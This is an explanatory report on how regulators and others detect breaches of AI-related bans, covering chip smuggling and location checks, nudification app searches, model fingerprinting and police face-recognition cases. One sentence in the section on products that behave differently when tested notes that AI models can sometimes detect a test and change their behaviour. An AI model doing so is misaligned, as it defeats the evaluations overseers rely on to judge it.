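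C4ADS had more success with the Chinese government's own records, which showed that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months, usually as part of much larger contracts. The buyers were apparently not hiding the purchases from their own government, so foreigners could find them in its records.

### How the cases came to light

In the big cases, a little-known company bought far more chips than it could plausibly use, a pattern that a regulator could look for. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

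Investigators of banned refrigerants had used the same test about 25 years earlier. Nepal declared 420 tonnes of CFC imports between early 1999 and mid-2000 but used only about 50 tonnes a year, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023). Smugglers carried the rest into India, often on handcarts.

American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro in March 2026. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that could neither store nor use them, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, all in April and May 2025. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the charges became public, so a lack of public cases doesn't mean that officials know of no violations. In a smaller case against Hao Global,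 a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100-equivalents reached China.

Singapore charged three men with a different offence, fraud, for allegedly misleading server suppliers about the final users of about $390 million of equipment (Fortune, 2025). To prove fraud, prosecutors have to show that the accused lied to the supplier, which may be easier than proving where the servers ended up. The accused include the chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first approved cloud partners in Southeast Asia, who has pleaded not guilty. Private messages can also help investigators, and Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, described them as revealing how the trade with both China and Russia works.

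The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, shows how hard it is to establish even whether chips are missing. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it didn't publish a count. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

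In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's restricted Blackwell technology in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). That is evidence of restricted hardware in China, but not that it came from Megaspeed's stock. If Nvidia's later count is right, the total in Epoch AI's list of known cases falls by as much as 111,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40%.

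### Checking where a chip is

An auditor who counts chips in a warehouse learns where they are that day. A location check would let the chip itself report, as often as the regulator likes. The usual proposal relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways, so

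maximum distance in kilometres = 150 × reply time in milliseconds

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 1,200 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A fast enough reply rules out China, but a slow one is inconclusive because ordinary network delays have the same effect. A chip won't reply at all if its owner has disconnected it. Someone who extracted the chip's secret key could also use a cheap device in Malaysia to answer for a chip in Shanghai.

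Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. Honest customers might find it useful for managing their equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for exported advanced chips, starting six months after it became law.

Regulators could also register chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. China used a similar bottleneck when it monitored the raw material for CFC-11. But registering new chips wouldn't cover those already in China. A regulator also can't determine from a location check which model a chip is running, so on its own the check would help enforce only bans that depend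 on where the hardware is or who owns it.

### Evasion moves, but not all of it

Smugglers change routes quickly. Chupilkin and colleagues found that new routes to Russia appeared within two to four months of the sanctions. Illegal HFCs, the refrigerants that replaced ozone-destroying gases, first entered Europe mainly through Poland and Bulgaria. When both countries tightened enforcement, Romania became an important entry point instead. Smugglers also change their methods. Sellers of illegal CFCs at first labelled new gas as recycled, then as a legal substitute, and sometimes hid it behind a layer of legal cylinders next to the container doors.

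Enforcement does more than move the trade around. According to *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2025), rerouting through Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic made up for less than 10% of the impact of the sanctions on Russia, but the share varied widely by product. For more than 450 products, the extra exports to the three countries replaced over half of the lost sales to Russia, and for laptops they exceeded the lost sales. China and Turkey also sold Russia many substitutes. AI chips are probably more like laptops than industrial machinery in this respect, because they are small, valuable and easy to resell.

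In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) through Russia. The ban reduced the amount that went missing compared with other goods, but not to zero.

With AI chips, the new route may not involve moving any goods. A Chinese company can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet, which was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Customs officers would see only a lawful delivery to Malaysia. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power.

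The United States tried to close both routes on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned buyers (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces the rule said it was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the hardware rules (BIS, 2026). It is too early to know whether the rule works. Evidence of a breach will now often be in a cloud company's customer records, which customs offices cannot search.

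### What sellers, banks and lenders can see

Intermediaries often know more than regulators because they deal with the violator directly. In 1997, for example, a Belgian company exposed one of Europe's first big CFC smuggling rings. It had bought supposedly recycled gas from a German firm, Taifun, and noticed Chinese markings on the cylinders. Tests found no impurities, so the gas couldn't have been recycled. The company told the authorities, who intercepted 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

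Banks may prevent some evasion without reporting anything. In some trades the buyer's bank issues a letter of credit, a promise to pay the seller, and both sides' banks must check who the customer is. Chupilkin and colleagues found that exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours rose less for products that usually rely on these letters. The bank checks are a likely reason, although such products may differ in other ways that make them harder to reroute. Banks' systems don't usually record a shipment's route, so a bank can verify the buyer and still miss goods that disappear in transit.

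Loan documents can also reveal hidden servers. Lenders want a precise description of their collateral, so a borrower who hides servers from foreign regulators may still have to list them. According to Chinese financing filings, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

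Relying on sellers to detect violations is risky because they profit from the sale. Nvidia officially approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A Chinese appliance company's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI still lists those 2,400 chips among the diverted ones. A regulator can use a seller's records as evidence, but it also needs to be able to inspect the warehouse itself.

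### Monitors can lose their mandate

For fifteen years a UN panel of experts investigated how North Korea evaded sanctions and published what it found. The Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia, which the panel had been investigating for buying North Korean weapons, vetoed the renewal. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions stayed in force.

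Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement that October, and it published its first report in May 2025. But the new team has no UN mandate, and neither China nor Russia belongs to it, so both can dismiss its findings as those of their rivals. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would face the same danger, since the United States and China would lead the body that monitors them both. The draft also lets each of them make independent checks, which would give some protection because a veto could not stop them.

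### Model files leave no customs record

Every method so far depends on counting physical things. A smuggled chip is missing from somewhere else, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. Even a 1,000-gigabyte model fits on a single portable drive, and sending it over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second would take a little over two hours.

Chinese engineers reportedly did something similar in March 2025. They flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). A customs officer who found the hard drives in their luggage could not have told from them what the engineers planned to do.

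Model files may carry traces of the hardware used to make them. Researchers found signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). Such traces suggest which type of chip a developer used, but not whether the developer smuggled the chip or rented it abroad. They would also not help detect violations of a ban on using a model, because running a model does not change its file.

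### Payment and hosting records

A banned service that sells to the public has to collect payments and host a website, and both usually involve companies that keep records. The best evidence of how useful these records can be comes from "nudification" services.

In 2024 Guardian reporters followed payments made to ClothOff, one of the best-known nudification apps. The money led to a London company called Texture Oasis, which purported to sell products for architectural and industrial design and appeared to be a front. Investigators then had a registered company to pursue, but they had not found the real owners. To a payment firm, the company would have looked like an ordinary design business unless someone compared the size and pattern of its sales with what such a business could plausibly sell.

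Hosting is concentrated in a few large companies. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, examined 85 nudification websites in July 2025. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 had used Google's sign-in system. A regulator could therefore have requested account records for most of these sites from three companies. Those records might include a false name, but probably also payment details and login addresses, which are harder to fake consistently.

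Sellers can respond by taking cryptocurrency or moving to hosts in countries that ignore such requests, though either change would probably lose them some customers. Payment records are also much more useful for finding providers than deployers. A regulator could use a mood-detection company's invoices to list employers to check, but an employer that turns on a banned feature in software it already pays for may make no new payment.

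## Testing suspect products from the outside

When a company sells a banned AI service to the public, investigators working for the regulator can use it too. They can search for the product, buy it, test its responses and monitor where it sends data, without entering the company's premises. Researchers and journalists have already found hundreds of nudification apps and websites this way. These methods work less well when the seller can recognise a tester, and outsiders may have nothing to test when AI is used inside a workplace.

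### Searching for nudification apps and trying them

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP), an American group that investigates technology companies, searched the Apple and Google app stores three times in 2026. For its January report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, it searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and installed apps that came up. It gave each app an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, so the tests harmed no real person, and asked the app to undress her or put her face on a naked body. TTP counted 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Because 38 were in both stores, the total was 64 different apps, although TTP later gave it as more than 100.

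TTP used fixed search rules for both *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, published in April, and *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps*, published in October 2026. The October search found 135 apps with 5.5 billion total downloads, compared with 705 million for the January apps. Nudification can hardly have grown eightfold in nine months. The October search terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which bring up popular general-purpose apps, and average downloads per app rose from 11 million to 41 million. Many people who downloaded these apps probably never used them to undress anyone.

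A seller can also keep suspicious words out of a product's description, so a regulator who reads only the description can miss what the product does. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, searched only for "face swap" and found 420 apps, of which they could test 155. They tried to put a clothed person's face on a nude body, using four pairs of pictures that varied by sex and skin tone. About 70% of the tested apps had no technical safeguard against this (80% in Apple's store, 59% in Google's), yet none described itself as a nudification app.

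Their procedure is a good model for an official test purchase. They created new accounts and paid for subscriptions with virtual cards, whereas TTP's January and April tests used only free features. If an app gave an unexplained error, they retried with two clothed pictures. If the retry worked, they concluded that the app had blocked the nudity. If it also failed, they excluded the app as broken. Without this check, they would have counted some broken apps as safe.

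Such a test produces nearly the evidence the EU ban requires, because a provider can be in breach for lacking reasonable safeguards. How the ban applies to an ordinary face-swap app may become clearer when the European Commission finishes its guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027. Testers should also record exactly what they saw and when, because an app's output can change. Two apps that produced nudity for TTP in January produced nothing more revealing than a bikini in April.

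Websites are harder to count because they have no central store. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found 181 sites for *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) by searching Google, Bing and Yahoo, following links from the results and collecting more links from social media. Its analysts inspected each site but generated no images, partly because they did not want to pay the operators. They therefore could not confirm that the sites produced what they offered. The list also leaves out anything that ordinary search engines cannot reach.

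| Search (all 2026) | Where they looked | How they decided | Found | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January | Top results for terms such as "nudify", plus a list from CNBC | Tested the apps | 64 apps | 27 or 28 by Apple, 31 by Google |
| Tech Transparency Project, April | First 10 results for 7 terms | Tested the apps | 18 of 46 Apple apps, 20 of 49 Google apps | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
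| Tech Transparency Project, October | First 15 results for 14 terms | Tested the apps | 135 apps | Some by both companies |
| Daffalla and colleagues, May | All results for "face swap" | Tested with four pairs of pictures | About 109 of 155 apps | — |
| ISD, March | Search engines, links, social media | Inspected the sites | 181 websites | — |

Estimates of traffic vary even more than counts of sites. The ten most popular sites on ISD's list had about 54 million visits a month last winter. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* gives just over 10 million for ten leading sites in October 2025. ISD included face-swap and image-editing sites that lacked safeguards, which probably explains much of the gap. ISD's figures are also a web analytics company's estimates, not the sites' own measurements.

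Advertisements are another way to find sellers, because Meta keeps a public library of the ads on its platforms. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted 11,336 such ads between February and early September. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but many had already reached users. At least 5,909, more than half, promoted websites or advertisers that Indicator had already reported to Meta, so checking new ads against a list of past offenders would have caught them. But ads are a limited guide to the market, because display ads brought only 2.7% of visits to the ten biggest sites on ISD's list. Over half of visits came from people who went straight to the site.

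A regulator that repeats the same search can easily conclude that companies are complying when banned apps have only become harder to find. ISD found nudification apps easily in both stores in March 2026, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up, which ISD took as a sign that the companies had acted. In October, TTP found that both stores blocked searches for "nudify" and "undress", but other search terms still led to dozens of apps. Apps that the stores had removed also still worked on TTP's test phones, so removing an app doesn't necessarily end its use.

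Public authorities have begun to act against sellers and app stores. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024, and had sued the operators of 22 by February 2026 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). In July 2026 the city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

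### Identifying the model behind a product

A tester can see what an app does but usually not which model it runs. This matters if a ban covers a particular model and someone resells it under another name. Asking the app doesn't help, because the seller can instruct it to give a false name. An alternative is model fingerprinting, which means identifying the model from the statistics of its answers.

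The basic method is a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the suspect product and to a reference copy of the banned model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare answers token by token and count the matches. The distance between the two models is

distance = average matches within the reference answers + average matches within the suspect's answers − 2 × average matches between the two sets

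As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt asks for the name of a fruit. The reference model answers "apple" 70% of the time and "mango" 30%, while the suspect answers "apple" 40% and "mango" 60%. Two answers from the reference model match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the suspect match with probability 0.52, and one from each matches with probability 0.46. The distance is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18, compared with 0 for two identical models.

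Small samples rarely give a distance of exactly zero, so the tester has to know how much distance chance alone would produce. A computer can estimate this by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two piles and measuring the distance between the piles, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of those distances are as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ, with a false alarm rate of about 5%.

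Gao and colleagues tried the test on a range of altered models, and it had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten answers per prompt. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from Meta's originals.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports much worse results for smaller models that the seller had quantised, or stored with less precise numbers to save money. The detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than guessing. The audit also found that answers from two copies of one model could differ considerably even when a reputable company ran it, because companies run models with different software.

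These errors matter differently to a customer and a regulator. A customer wants to know whether the seller has secretly substituted a cheaper model. A regulator looking for a banned model can usually ignore quantisation, since a compressed copy presumably still falls under the ban. But if ordinary software differences make the banned model look like a different model, the regulator may clear a guilty seller. Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two models are the same, because the sample may have been too small.

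Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, makes the problem worse because it changes a model's answers. The test may then correctly show that the product differs from the original. That result is useful to a customer who paid for the original, but it could easily lead a regulator to mistake a lightly retrained copy of the banned model for a different model.

Comparing the suspect with several models would help. Suppose it is 0.03 away from the banned model, two known copies of the banned model are 0.02 apart, and the nearest lawful model is 0.15 away (these numbers are also invented). The suspect is then probably a version of the banned model. Heavier fine-tuning would weaken the resemblance, and a lawful model trained on the banned model's answers might also resemble the banned model. A close match is therefore a good reason to demand the seller's records, but it is weak proof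 by itself.

A newer test, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester typically generates 100 answers from the reference model and uses that model's internal probabilities to rank the suspect's answer among them. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. Asking each question once also looks more like ordinary use than asking it ten times. However, the tester needs the reference model's probabilities, which a company may not provide for a closed model. *DiFR* itself proposes a check that also relies on a shared random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, so it suits a provider willing to cooperate.

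Anyone can download a reference copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, but a closed model may go offline when a ban begins. Gao and colleagues' test requires only a reference model's answers, so a regulator could record the closed model's answers to a fixed set of prompts before then.

### What network traffic reveals

A program that uses a hosted model has to send data to it over the internet. Encryption hides the content but usually not the destination, because the user's computer has to look up the server's address and connect to it. Whoever runs the local network can log those connections.

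Australia barred the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and other governments imposed similar limits. To help enforce such a ban, a department can block the company's servers and search its own logs for attempts to reach them. One connection may only mean that someone followed a link out of curiosity, but thousands of requests at regular intervals would suggest that a program depends on the service.

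The logs don't show the use of a model that runs on the user's own computer. DeepSeek publishes the weights of many of its models, so an employee can download one, or bring it to work on a portable drive, and run it without connecting to DeepSeek. Whether that breaks the rule depends on its wording, since many governments were mainly worried about data reaching China. Nudification models can also be run locally. ISD cites research that found nearly 35,000 downloadable models customised to reproduce real people's likenesses, which can be run at home without visiting a nudification website.

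Logs can also miss models used through hosted services, because they would show only a connection to the cloud company. Several American cloud companies offer DeepSeek's models this way. Buyers may not know which model they are using. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about firms unknowingly relying on Chinese AI inside "open-source" software.

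A government department can read its own logs at any time, but a market surveillance authority would have to ask a private company for its logs, which would warn the company that it is under suspicion. The authority could instead obtain records from the company's internet provider, but that may require legal powers it lacks.

### Products that behave differently when tested

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while polluting far above the legal limit on the road. In the official test, a car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads, in one case from Los Angeles to Seattle and back.

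The limit for nitrogen oxide emissions was 0.043 grams per kilometre. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times that amount and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road as well, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation. The group that paid for the study had expected to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, and had not been looking for fraud.

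Volkswagen's software recognised the official test from clues such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure, and ran the emissions controls fully only during it. The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars that December, but California's regulator tested them again and found emissions were still too high. The company confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software, and 11 million worldwide.

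The road test revealed the fraud because it resembled ordinary driving. Testing two Volkswagens was enough to raise suspicion because their emissions were so far above the limit and cars of the same model ran the same software. An online product can behave differently for each customer, so a small test is much less reliable.

*Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), an account of a Wired investigation, reports that more than 400 nudification apps and websites apparently hid their real function in 2026. The apps posed as language tutors, pet photo editors or workout coaches. After installation, each contacted a server that determined whether to unlock a hidden deepfake tool. Investigators could not work out all the rules, but downloading the app directly after clicking a sexually explicit ad on Meta's platforms appeared to be one trigger. A tester who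 found the same app by searching the store might see only the language lessons.

Apple gave a different explanation, saying that the apps had complied when it reviewed them and that the developers later replaced the content on a website that the apps loaded their material from. If Apple is right, repeating the test a month later would catch the change. If the server also selects which users see the hidden tool, repeating the test won't help unless the testers look like real customers. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps hid abusive deepfake tools from reviewers* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps from the network.

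Checking the installed software for changes would not have solved the problem either. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes that inspectors record a hash of approved software to detect later tampering. That could work for a military drone that carries all its software on board. With these apps, the developer could change what users saw by editing a website, without changing the app's hash.

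A regulator should therefore install the app as a customer would, through its ad, using an ordinary phone and a new account. It should then install the same app from a store search. If the two copies behave differently, the difference is evidence of concealment, as it was with Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions results.

Testing with several accounts is more likely to reveal a hidden tool than testing with one. Suppose an app shows its hidden tool to 5% of new users, chosen at random. One tester would miss it 95% of the time, but the chance that 59 testers all miss it is 0.95⁵⁹, about 5%. This calculation fails if the operator can recognise the testers, for example because all 59 phones use the regulator's office network. AI models can also sometimes detect a test and change their behaviour.

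### Why workplace use escapes outside tests

A call centre that secretly scores its agents' moods offers the public no product that a regulator could find or buy. The regulator might buy the software from its vendor and test it, but the test would show only that the software can read emotions in a voice, not whose voices the call centre analyses.

Fingerprinting requires sending prompts and reading the answers, but in this case only the manager sees the scores. Network traffic may also look normal. If the software runs on the company's own server, the recordings never leave the building, and if it runs in the cloud, they may be sent along with the rest of the company's phone data. An investigator who posed as a job applicant and reached a video interview still wouldn't see the program analysing the recording.

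Mittelsteadt notes that AI algorithms leave no obvious visible markers when they run. The employer therefore doesn't need to build a product that recognises inspectors, as Volkswagen did.

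## Insiders, complaints and journalists

Insiders can reveal workplace uses of AI that outside tests miss. A call-centre agent can't test the program that scores her mood, for example, but she may see the scores on a manager's screen, and the technician who installed the program knows what it does. The best-documented breaches of AI restrictions so far involve police use of face recognition, and they came to light mainly through emails, records requests and leaked files.

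### San Francisco's borrowed searches

San Francisco's ban on face recognition took effect on 15 July 2019. It covers search results as well as software, so officers may not ask another police force to run a search. Receiving a result without asking for it does not violate the ban, as long as the department logs the event in its annual surveillance report, according to the city code published by American Legal Publishing.

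The San Francisco Police Department (2023) admitted four requests in a letter to the city's Board of Supervisors. In May 2020 one officer twice sent photographs of suspects to a "fusion center", an office that pools information from many police forces. In June 2021 a second officer sent pictures from a stabbing to a fusion center and, six days later, to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches produced a match.

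The first officer may not have known the rule, because the department did not hold its first training on it until September 2020, fourteen months after the ban began. The second officer had less excuse, because the whole force had been told in a January 2021 bulletin that getting face recognition results from outside agencies was unlawful, with very narrow exceptions.

Outsiders had found evidence before the police letter. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* (2025) reports that Secure Justice, a nonprofit that campaigns for oversight of surveillance, says it obtained documents in 2021 showing that the police had outsourced searches to Daly City and a regional fusion center. Most people learned of the practice only in May 2024, from a Washington Post investigation of cities with bans. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition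 asking others* reported that the newspaper counted at least five outsourced searches in San Francisco. According to a later Biometric Update article, the police admitted to six. Nobody outside the police can be sure that any of these counts is complete.

The city's law allows private groups to enforce it. They must first notify the city, which has 30 days to correct the violation. If it doesn't, they can sue, and the city pays their legal fees if they win. Secure Justice sued in 2024, alleging breaches of the face recognition ban and 42 failures to give required notices. The case was still open in autumn 2025, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

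Matt Dorsey, a city supervisor, proposed removing the right to legal fees that September, arguing that it encouraged "baseless but costly lawsuits". Courts had rejected an earlier suit over police use of private cameras. The EFF, a digital rights group and one of the losing parties, defends the fees as an important way to hold officials to the law. The fees matter for detection because a small nonprofit that cannot recover its costs has little reason to spend years requesting documents. The city attorney, who might otherwise enforce the law, also represents the police. In July 2026 the supervisors weakened another check by voting to audit the city's surveillance technology every five years instead of every year, Mission Local (2026) reported.

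### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police from using face recognition in 2020, after they admitted that they had hidden their use of it from the City Council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). The council relaxed the ban in 2022. Police could then submit a still image from a violent crime to a state fusion center, but they could not use live face recognition, and they had to report their searches to the council every quarter (Biometric Update).

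Meanwhile Project NOLA, a private nonprofit run by a former police officer, had built a network of cameras that compared passing faces with a watch list and sent possible matches to officers' phones. In May 2025 the Washington Post revealed that police had relied on the network for at least two years, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI* (2025). The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. None appeared in the quarterly reports, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that the police were complying.

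The council lacked a record of how the police used the network, though the network itself was not much of a secret. Its operator, Bryan Lagarde, told NPR he had been open about face recognition from the start, according to Michigan Public (2025).

The police paused the alerts in April 2025, while the newspaper was still asking questions. But officers were still sending Lagarde photographs of suspects in November, according to emails that Matthew Wollenweber, a local security engineer, obtained through public records requests. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes the emails. In one, Lagarde told a detective about a visit from the police chief, said he hoped to "switch PN back on" soon, and added that he had reactivated the detective's account.

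These emails are evidence of the most recent well-documented breach, and they show why a regulator should not treat a promise to stop as the end of a case. They don't show how much use continued. Project NOLA told Biometric Update that police requests for its video fell by nearly 80% after supervisors reportedly warned officers that they could face discipline. Wollenweber found no order telling officers to stop, and has received no records from after November.

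Wollenweber also filed complaints, which the police dismissed because they said sending a photograph to Project NOLA was not a "use" of face recognition. San Francisco's law leaves less room for that argument because it also covers information obtained from the technology. According to Wollenweber (2025), *NOPD is using images of you from more than 5,000 cameras*, the police had earlier told him that they had no records of using face recognition.

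Publicity also distorted the complaint figures. In the first three months of 2026, the New Orleans Office of the Independent Police Monitor referred 105 misconduct complaints to internal investigators, compared with 88 in all of 2025. Its *Monthly Community Report March 2026* (2026) attributes the increase largely to allegations about face recognition based on social media posts and released records. The rate had risen almost fivefold, but the alleged conduct dated from 2024 and 2025. Some people had complained to both offices, so the same allegation could count twice.

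The council considered an ordinance that would have loosened the rules, but its sponsor withdrew it in August 2025 (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)).

### The Clearview AI leak

Clearview AI, an American company, sells a search engine for faces. By early 2020 its database contained about three billion photographs taken from the internet. An anonymous source later gave BuzzFeed News records listing 1,803 publicly funded American agencies whose employees had used or tried the software before February 2020, often with little public oversight.

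The reporters asked the agencies to confirm the records. According to FlowingData (2021), 335 public bodies confirmed that employees had tested or worked with the software, 210 denied it and 1,161 did not respond. Some denials may have been honest, because an officer could have tried the software without telling a superior. Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed that the data were genuine. Most of this use broke no AI ban, since few places had one, but the leak revealed far more hidden use than any single agency's records could have.

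Canada's federal police, the RCMP, broke the law. They initially denied using Clearview, as Warburton (2021) reported for Reuters. They admitted it in February 2020, one day after the company said someone had stolen its entire customer list, according to The Logic. The timing suggests the theft forced the admission, though journalists and privacy officials were already asking questions. The RCMP had been using the software for several months and continued until Clearview left Canada that July.

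The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *RCMP's use of Clearview AI's facial recognition technology violated Privacy Act* (2021) reported that an official investigation had found the police ran hundreds of searches of a database that Clearview had compiled illegally. The police had said the licences were for child exploitation cases, but could link only 6% of the searches to the units handling those cases. They could not account for 85%, according to The Tyee's *RCMP Fails To Explain How It Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition* (2021). The investigators could therefore prove that the searches had happened, but not what most of them were for.

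### Why the known cases mislead

| Breach | What exposed it | Time from first known use to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, outsourced searches | Documents obtained by a nonprofit, then a police letter | 2 years 9 months |
| New Orleans, live alerts | A newspaper investigation | At least 2 years |
| New Orleans, requests after the pause | Emails released under public records law | About six months |
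| Canada, Clearview searches | Press questions and a stolen customer list | Several months |

These times are probably shorter than those for hidden use in general, because the table cannot include breaches that nobody has found yet. The violators are also all public bodies in countries where residents can demand official records. A private employer has no duty to release such records, so it could run mood detection for years without having to answer a letter from someone like Wollenweber.

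In each case the violator also depended on another police force, a nonprofit or a software company, which had its own copy of the messages or usage records. An organisation that ran the software on its own computers would have left less evidence with others, so these cases give little reason to think that outsiders would find the most self-contained violations.

Some evidence may become harder to obtain. *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) describes a US Department of Homeland Security document that sets out plans to give local police the face recognition technology that federal immigration agents use. Requests to colleagues in other forces for searches exposed the San Francisco officers, and an officer with such an app would not need to make them. In Britain, officials often refuse information requests about AI in the immigration system on grounds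 of national security, according to Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026). The group knows of at least one case in which the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. It doesn't allege that the government broke an AI ban, but such refusals would also protect an agency that had broken one.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

There are too few AI cases to compare the roles of journalists, employees and regulators in detecting violations, but corporate fraud has a much longer record. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first brought each one to light.

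Employees exposed 17% of the cases. The media exposed 13%, as did regulators from outside the financial markets, such as industry regulators. Auditors found 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American financial regulator, found only 7%. No group dominated, which suggests that a regulator should make it easy for many kinds of people to come forward.

These figures probably don't carry over directly to AI bans. Investors lose money when a fraud collapses, and lawyers then look for someone to sue. But a person may never learn that an AI system has secretly scored them. The figures also cover only the frauds that somebody found.

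The same economists later tried to estimate the rest in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023). They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, in 2002. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had good reason to distrust the old accounts, and investors and journalists looked at those companies more closely too. If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud found among them was fraud that would normally have stayed hidden. The calculation is

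share normally detected = fraud rate found at other companies ÷ fraud rate found at former Andersen clients

Suppose the extra scrutiny uncovers fraud at 9 of every 100 former Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny uncovers it at 3 of every 100 other companies (invented numbers). The normal detection rate is then 3 ÷ 9, or one third. The real data also gave a rate of about one third, from which the economists estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in a given year (95% confidence interval 7 to 14%).

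The estimate that ordinary scrutiny catches a third of frauds is too low if Andersen's clients really were more dishonest, and too high if the new auditors also missed some frauds. Because of the second possibility, the economists present two thirds as a minimum for the undetected share.

Hidden AI use is probably harder to find than fraud, because auditors, analysts and shareholders look at listed companies' accounts, but no comparable groups look at employers' software.

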